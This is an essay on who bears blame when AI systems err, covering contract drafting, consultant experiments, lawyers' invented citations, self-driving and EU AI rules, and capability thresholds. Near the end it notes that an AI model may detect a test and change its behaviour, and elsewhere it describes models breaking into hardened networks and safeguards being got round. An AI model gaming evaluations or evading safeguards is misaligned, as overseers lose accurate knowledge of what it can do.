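A developer with thousands of customers can easily test 300 tables, which a single customer often can't do. *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (Strasser, 2021) observes that we hold adults more responsible than children partly because adults can better anticipate consequences and intervene. By the same reasoning, developers should bear more of the duty to test for general weaknesses. But a deployer knows better than the developer what its own scans look like, so it should at least try the system on those.

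### Four versions of the misread table

In the earlier supply contract example, the system matched a price to the wrong part, the manager signed after skimming the draft, and the customer overpaid by €40,000. Suppose the system misreads one scanned table in ten.

Even if nobody knows about the weakness, a developer that sold the system for drafting contracts is to blame, because contracts often contain tables and it should have tested the system on them. The company that bought the system should have tried it on old contracts. The manager has a good excuse, since her employer gave her the system and the clauses it wrote were excellent. If the fault appeared only with a rare combination of font and shading, there might be nobody to blame, though the company would still owe the customer the money.

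Now suppose the developer has tested the system on scanned tables and hidden the result. It is plainly to blame, even if it wasn't certain of the error rate. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be blameworthy for doing something they suspect might be wrong. An engineer who has noticed a few misread tables therefore can't use not knowing the exact error rate as an excuse. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that the staff who wrote the manual hadn't heard about the test, if the company kept the result from them. The manager has a stronger excuse than before, because the developer withheld what she needed to know.

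In a different version, the manual tells users that the system misreads about one scanned table in ten and that they must compare every price with the original. The manager read this in spring but isn't thinking of it when she signs in autumn. Zimmerman would count her as ignorant at that moment. Other philosophers reply that people can be blamed for ignoring something they know even if they aren't thinking of it at the time, since we blame a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. That seems right for the manager too, unless her employer allowed her only five minutes per contract. Then she knew about the danger but had too little time to check the prices, and much of the blame is her employer's.

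The last version is the hardest to judge. The developer publishes a 150-page report that puts the system at level 2.3 for visual perception, and every draft carries a warning that AI can make mistakes. Both statements are true, but the manager can't tell from either that she should check the prices. A general warning doesn't help her find errors that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls "local" and "opaque", so she is hardly better informed than if the developer had hidden the result. If the company has technical staff who can interpret "level 2.3", they should now test the system on the company's own scans. Publishing a profile shifts part of the burden only to people who can read it and act on it.

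### An experiment with consultants

People may fail to apply even a fairly specific warning. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment using GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half invented a shoe and planned its launch, a set of 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well in trials. The others advised a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong at first. The company's spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with its staff contained details that changed the answer.

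In each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand case: right answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On the brand case, the two groups with GPT-4 answered correctly about 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. BCG's report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), gives the drop as 23% because it measures the same difference relative to the 84.5% of correct answers in the group without GPT-4.

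For the brand case, the overview showed an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned against relying on it heavily for such problems. The consultants who received this warning did about 11 points worse than those who didn't. Candelon and colleagues suspect that half an hour of training made them overconfident. The difference could be chance, but a rough 95% interval runs from 23 points worse to 1 point better, so the overview is unlikely to have helped much. The overview also taught consultants how to write instructions for GPT-4, so we can't isolate the effect of the warning.

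Graders who didn't know the right answer rated recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 as more persuasive, even when only wrong recommendations were compared. A manager who skims a well-argued draft will therefore see little sign that it is wrong.

The researchers chose a case that would mislead GPT-4, so the experiment shows what can happen when AI fails, not how often it fails. The consultants had an incentive to get the case right because the results affected their bonuses.

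### Whether better models solve the problem

*GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which BCG's consultants attempted three tasks outside their skills: cleaning data by writing code, building a tool to predict sports results, and judging whether ChatGPT's statistics made sense. BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* (2024) reports that, with AI, they reached 86% of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task, a 49-point improvement. This success complicates responsibility, because someone who can write code only with AI may not be able to check it.

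Models have improved greatly since then. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases, and the best scored above 87%, with partial credit. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for every leading model. GPT-4's mistake on the brand case is therefore weak evidence of how current models would handle it.

But these scores are for AI working alone, and people may pay less attention as its mistakes become rarer. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Those with better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with worse AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on recent models, calls for employers to redesign what they ask of the people who supervise AI. If Dell'Acqua's result holds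 for today's systems, telling people to be careful would not be enough.

### What people infer from one success

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extend their trust from one task to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed consistent patterns, which a program could partly predict from the text of the questions. People were also more likely to revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

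These inferences can make a better model more dangerous. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can also do the simpler kind, and gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers. It gets a third of them wrong.

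To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they were more than 50% sure of it. If users required 99% confidence, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last. The gap was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the calculation used a program's predictions of people's beliefs instead of their actual decisions. The result is therefore better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is large. All eight models are also now old.

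Other experiments also suggest that people treat AI as if it were a person. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people expected ChatGPT to do worse on mathematics problems that people find harder, although its results were unrelated to human difficulty. They still expected this after seeing many of its results, but they over-relied on it less often when the researchers made it appear less human. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to the choices people make than to the ones it made.

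This habit usually works with people, so a manager who applies it to an AI system isn't being foolish, and that strengthens her excuse. It also weakens the developer's excuse, because a developer who knows that users will make this mistake can't claim it was unforeseeable.

### Whom people blame

A system's reputation for competence can keep people from objecting even when they are right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two ships nearby had identified the airliner correctly but didn't object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains thought the *Vincennes*'s sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew better information.

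Using AI can affect who gets the blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy compared car warning systems that used AI with purely mechanical ones. Participants regarded both as tools, but they assigned a share of the responsibility only to the AI. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people who saw a human-like mind in an AI blamed it more and the company behind it less. The person at the controls isn't necessarily blamed less, however. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, when a human driver and an automated car both made errors, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame.

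These bystanders' reactions to short descriptions suggest that a developer whose product seems intelligent may escape some criticism for its failures. They don't establish who deserves blame.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Professionals have a stricter duty to know a tool's limits. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and cited six nonexistent cases in a brief. He told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, but he had failed to find one of them elsewhere and had asked ChatGPT whether it was real. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the brief without checking it. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth and had kept defending the cases after the other side questioned them.

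Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. That duty doesn't depend on knowing how often a model invents cases, because a lawyer should look up a citation whoever supplied it. The check takes minutes, and lawyers are trained to do it. The manager with the price table had much less reason to suspect a problem and no such professional rule to follow.

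By 2025, ignorance was an even weaker excuse. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court in London considered two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's own research. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also held that publishing guidance about AI was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure lawyers follow it. Models have changed since then, but the leading ones still differ widely in how often they guess, and the duty to check remains the same.

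### The responsibility gap

The lawyers could easily have prevented the harm, whereas Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap concerns cases in which nobody could. He was thinking of machines that learn and change their own rules as they work, so their makers and operators can no longer fully predict or control them. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is responsible for the harm.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a choice that neither controlled, and pointless to blame a machine that can't suffer punishment. But he allowed that if the makers disclose that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on responsibility for that risk.

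Critics think the responsibility gap is exaggerated. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether one arises depends on whether people choose to build and accept machines that nobody can answer for. Someone who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but we still blame them for releasing it.

Others would fill the gap by agreement. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then have somebody to hold to account, but blaming a volunteer for something she couldn't foresee is like making her pay another person's fine. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps: in culpability, in moral accountability, in public accountability, and in people's willingness to prevent harm. A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody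 is culpable.

How far tests can narrow the gap in culpability depends on how specifically people must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats this as part of a major debate about whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them at all. If someone causes a broken arm, Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think that person must have foreseen that kind of event to be responsible for it. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough if the person could have foreseen that somebody might get hurt.

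A graded test can satisfy even the stricter requirement. It doesn't show which tables a system will misread, but a developer that knows its system misreads one scanned table in ten, and that its customers process 50,000 a year, can expect about 5,000 misreadings a year. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning in use. Many language models stay fixed after training, so a developer can test the same model that its customers will use.

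A responsibility gap remains for failures that the tests didn't cover. Perhaps nobody thought to test the ability that failed, or perhaps the system behaves differently with real customers than it did in testing. If the developer took reasonable care, such a failure may be nobody's fault.

### Whether disclosure lets developers shift the blame

A developer could abuse this by listing hundreds of weaknesses and blaming the user whenever one causes harm. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The manager who has five minutes to check a contract is in that position.

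The objection is a good argument against treating disclosure as a complete defence. Suppose 1,000 companies each handle 50 scanned contracts a year, and checking the prices in each contract takes ten minutes. Together they would spend more than 8,000 hours a year working around a fault that the developer might be able to fix once. If the developer can fix it at reasonable cost, a warning isn't an adequate substitute. Keeping the weakness secret would be worse, though, because users would have the same faulty system and no chance to protect themselves.

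Disclosure can also be much better than a long list. Morris and colleagues suggest tutorials that let users see a system fail, and systems that point out a relevant weakness when somebody makes a request, or recommend a more suitable model. A contract system could highlight any prices it had read from a scan. They concede that information about uneven abilities may confuse people. A developer can test a warning by planting errors in the drafts and comparing how many errors users catch with and without it. If users catch no more errors with the warning, the developer has little basis for saying that they should have known about the weakness.

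A clear warning may add more to the user's blame than it takes away from the developer's. Strasser doubts that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. A manager who ignores a clear instruction to check the prices may be fully to blame for signing the contract, while the developer is fully to blame for selling a contract system that it could easily have trained to read tables.

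## Laws and safety rules that tie duties to test results

After the customer has overpaid, people argue about whether the manager should have checked the prices. Lawmakers can settle much of that argument in advance by deciding which abilities a system must have, who sets the standard, what follows from passing or failing, and who answers for any harm. Britain's legislation on self-driving cars covers all of this, though most of the legislation has yet to take effect.

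### Self-driving cars in Britain

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or watching the car or the road in order to step in immediately. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes, and must specify the places and circumstances in which it does. A car might pass for motorways in dry weather but fail for narrow streets in snow.

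The transport secretary must also write a set of safety principles, which Parliament has to approve. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This human baseline is unusual because it describes how people should drive rather than how a sample of them did. The government's draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard above the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

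The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to the emergency services. The transport secretary must "have particular regard" to them, but the draft doesn't make each one a minimum requirement. It leaves open whether excellent hazard detection could make up for a failure to understand a police officer's hand signals. It could not do so on the road, because a car that detects the officer early still can't follow a signal it can't interpret.

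Some people asked the government for a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It declined, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 600 million miles before we could be 95% confident that its rate was below that. The main American study that the draft cites, by the robotaxi company Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, a difference that is easier to establish because such crashes are more common than deaths.

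Those miles were all in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that the results will carry over to London's complex roads. The tenth draft principle addresses this concern by requiring comparisons with human drivers to use similar places and representative British drivers.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If the car commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, the transport secretary may suspend the authorisation.

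The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, users-in-charge remain liable if they leave the car parked illegally, don't pay a toll, or tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. They must also be fit to drive, because the car may signal them to take over. It must give them enough time to prepare, and their immunity ends when that time runs out. If a car is authorised to travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

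Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident caused by a self-driving car, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait for the insurer and the manufacturer to settle whether the software was at fault.

The Act largely avoids putting people in Elish's "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a system they barely control. A car that needs someone to watch it fails the test, and the person in the seat is its driver. If a car passes, nobody has to supervise it, although the user-in-charge must respond when it signals for help.

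Nobody in Britain has this protection yet. The transport secretary can't authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that it would receive the principles in 2027. CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the whole system to be running in the second half of 2027. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses began on 15 May 2026, and from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a car as "self-driving" unless the government has approved it as such.

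Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but they didn't use the new permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene. That driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. The Act should eventually stop drivers from being held responsible for the software's mistakes.

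### European duties on accuracy and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bases its strictest duties mainly on what a system is for, not on how it scores. These duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams, and safety functions in products such as medical devices. Drafting supply contracts isn't on the list, so the duties would not have helped the manager with the misread price table.

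Article 15 requires such a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently. It gives no figure and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of suitable benchmarks. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the regulation think tank CERRE, treats the meaning of "appropriate accuracy" as one of the open questions. Until standards settle it, developers ("providers" in the Act) have considerable freedom to choose their own measures.

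For an uneven system, the disclosure rules may matter more. Suppose a system judges 98% of typed applications correctly but only 60% of scanned ones, and one application in twenty is a scan. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, so an employer who saw only that figure would have no reason to worry about the scans. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the accuracy found in testing and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. The developer would have to mention the scans if it knew about the problem or could have foreseen it. The instructions must also be concise and comprehensible to deployers. A 150-page report that puts visual perception at "level 2.3" would probably not meet that requirement.

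The employer also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data suit the system's purpose, so it could not keep feeding scans to a system that can't read them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using it. An employer that allowed its staff a few seconds per application would struggle to show that it had supported their oversight.

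A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher if the company is large. The fine goes to the state, so a rejected applicant would have to seek compensation under another law.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that check compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employer that buys a ranking system before these rules apply has to ask for the test results itself.

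### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's revised rules on compensation, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), take effect sooner. They make manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, including software. They apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved forward by one day. Liability is strict, so victims must show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

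In a product liability case, a court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. No regulator sets a pass mark for this, but test results are evidence. Proving a defect in a language model might require knowledge that only its developer has. According to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*, a court may presume a defect or a causal link if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is at least likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A developer that hides a bad test result may therefore be worse off than one that publishes it.

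Under the directive's recitals, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, which limits how much it can protect a developer. Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though member states may restrict it. The developer's own knowledge does not matter, so a company that never tested its system on scans could not use the defence if such tests were already well known.

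The customer who overpaid €40,000 would still get nothing under these rules. The European Parliament's summary says they cover damage to natural persons, which excludes companies, and an overpayment isn't an injury or damage to property. The customer would have to rely on the contract or national law. The directive would be much more relevant if a medical system's misreading had made somebody ill.

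### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. State officials used a programme that lets them relax particular rules for a company while they study the results. The trial covered renewals of about 190 common medicines for patients already taking them, but excluded many painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections.

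Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class alone. The trial therefore tested the system on the actual job, and the system could gain permission only one class at a time. It was also supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

But 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If the doctors found no mistakes in the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, or 120 mistakes in 10,000 renewals. That rate might be tolerable for a hay fever tablet but not for a blood thinner, so it is hard to justify using the same sample size for every class of drug.

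Doctronic also gave regulators results from 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians 99.2% of the time. The plans differed in four cases, but a disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. The comparison also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. In urgent care, a patient arrives with a complaint and the clinician looks for its cause. With a renewal, the danger is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine, and the patient doesn't think to mention it. A system could do well in urgent care and still be poor at catching these changes.

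The company took out malpractice insurance that covered the AI system, and said the system would be held to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. That can only be true of the standard of care, because a doctor who makes a serious mistake may lose her licence and her living, and the system has neither to lose. The insurer and the company would pay the patient. Still, an insurer that has to pay for errors has good reason to find out how often they happen, which may help patients as much as the review of the first 250.

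### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers of the most powerful models run some tests in which a good result leads to restrictions, rather than to permission as it does for cars and prescriptions. A capability threshold is a tested level of ability at which a law or company policy imposes a duty.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model can be Critical if it can find unknown flaws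 in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both on its hardest simulated company network and reported the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. Both models broke into it without help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

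The institute says the results support OpenAI's rating. They don't show how the models would perform against a company that was actively defending its network, because the test network had no active defenders and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The models' safeguards were also off, which suits a threshold test because its purpose is to find out what a model could do if somebody got round them. A hospital deciding whether to use a system would need it tested with the safeguards on, because that is how the hospital will use it.

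The models' weaknesses don't affect the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra still gets some easy questions wrong and often guesses when it doesn't know a fact. These are good reasons to supervise its work, but they don't protect companies whose networks it can break into.

Anthropic dealt with a similar problem by releasing one model in two versions on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. An ability profile isn't enough to decide who should have access, because a security team needs the same skills as an attacker. Anthropic therefore has to judge the applicant as well as the model. The arrangement also depends on the safeguards, because anyone who gets round them in Fable has much of what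 Mythos offers.

Company thresholds do little to establish who is responsible for harm, because they are promises about a developer's own conduct and give victims no right to compensation. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow policies that set such thresholds. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, but the money doesn't go to victims.

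### Measuring computing power or ability

That California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers chose these thresholds because computing power is easy to count and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

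In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence against relying on training-compute thresholds. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in models' abilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. If California's officials count operations the same way, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

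Fixed compute thresholds also become less useful every year. Ho and colleagues, whose scale underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the European threshold.

Kaplan's paper is relevant to proposals to deliberately slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. Anyone who wants to do this needs to know how fast abilities are growing. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it might slow progress even if computing power is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

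Measuring ability directly has problems too. A general index can rise steadily while one dangerous skill jumps, as happened on the institute's hardest network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The index's units are also arbitrary, so a rule against gaining more than ten points a year would mean little until someone established what ten points allow a model to do. A sensible rule might require testing for models above a computing-power threshold, set low enough to include efficient ones, and base the developer's duties on the test results.

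### Weakest ability for permission, strongest for danger

Permission depends on a system's weakest ability, as in weakest-link scoring. Danger depends roughly on the strongest ability, as is often said, though a harmful task can also require several abilities. Suppose that the two systems used earlier to compare scoring rules are tested on programming, planning and vision, and that one has levels of 6, 6 and 1 and the other 4, 4 and 4. The table gives each system's lowest margin (level minus demand) on three tasks with invented demands.

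| Task | Demands (programming, planning, vision) | Lowest margin, uneven system | Lowest margin, even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website from a sketch | 3, 2, 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Break into a hardened network | 5, 5, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Forge a passport | 2, 3, 5 | −4 | −1 |

The uneven system can't be trusted to build the website, because it can't read the sketch. It also can't forge a passport. But it can break into the network, which requires no vision, and being able to do one harmful task is enough to make it dangerous. The even system can build the website and can't do either of the harmful tasks.

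For permission, what matters is the lowest margin on the one task that the system will do:

fit for task t if minᵢ (cᵢ − Dₜᵢ) ≥ 0,

where cᵢ is the system's level in ability i and Dₜᵢ is the task's demand for it. For danger, we calculate the same minimum for every harmful task h and take the highest:

dangerous if maxₕ minᵢ (cᵢ − Dₕᵢ) ≥ 0.

A system with a jagged profile therefore tends to fail at ordinary jobs, which mix many abilities, but it may still be very well suited to some harmful task. The danger is greater than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, people can supply the abilities the system lacks, so a forger with good eyesight and a system that plans well might produce the passport together. Second, a criminal may need to supply those abilities only once, whereas a company that combines people with AI has to pay somebody to do so all day.

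Attackers can also fail many times and still do harm. Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of its tries. At $168 a try, 60 tries would cost about $10,000 and have a 95% chance of at least one success, if the tries were independent and nobody noticed the failures. The danger therefore depends on the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries (pass@k). A system that read price tables correctly 5% of the time would be useless, so permission to use it for that work depends on the chance of succeeding in all k tries (pass^k).

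It also makes sense to place the burden of proof differently for dangerous abilities than for abilities that a system needs to work safely. A regulator should assume that a car can't handle snow until somebody shows that it can. With a dangerous ability, the safer assumption is that a model has it until good tests make this unlikely, because a low score may only mean that the testers used poor instructions or gave up too early. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

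### When developers grade themselves

A developer usually benefits from a high score on a test for permission and a low score on a test for danger, and it may run either test itself. For most of the high-risk uses on the EU's list, including choosing job applicants, the developer assesses its own system without an independent body (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*). It checks its own quality management, technical documents and design process (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). In Britain the transport secretary will decide whether a car passes, but much of the evidence will come from the company that wants to sell it. Even the peer-reviewed Waymo study that the government cites was Waymo's own.

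A developer can get a favorable test result without falsifying anything. Suppose five versions of a test are equally reasonable, and a system's scores on them vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. Reporting only the highest of the five scores will raise the result by 2.3 points on average. A developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold can report only the lowest, which will reduce the result by the same amount on average. It can also stop improving its instructions to the model as soon as it gets the result it wants.

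Some companies also cheat on tests outright. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers uncovered this by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. An AI model may detect a test and change its behaviour even if its developer never intended to deceive anyone.

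OpenAI's "Critical" rating is more credible than a favourable one would have been, because it committed the company to burdensome safeguards, and the institute's results later supported it. But this is only one case, and the rating was obvious because the models succeeded in every completed run. When a model falls just short of a threshold, a developer can more easily persuade itself that safeguards aren't needed, and one honest rating in an obvious case doesn't show what it would do in a close one.

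Developers know their models best and can test them during training, and these advantages would be lost if outsiders did all the testing. Outsiders also make mistakes, as the institute's set-up error shows. It would be reasonable for the developer to test first and publish its methods, and for an independent body to repeat a sample of the tests with private tasks. A regulator can buy a car and drive it, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a closed AI model without its safeguards. The developer can therefore refuse unless a law requires it to give access.
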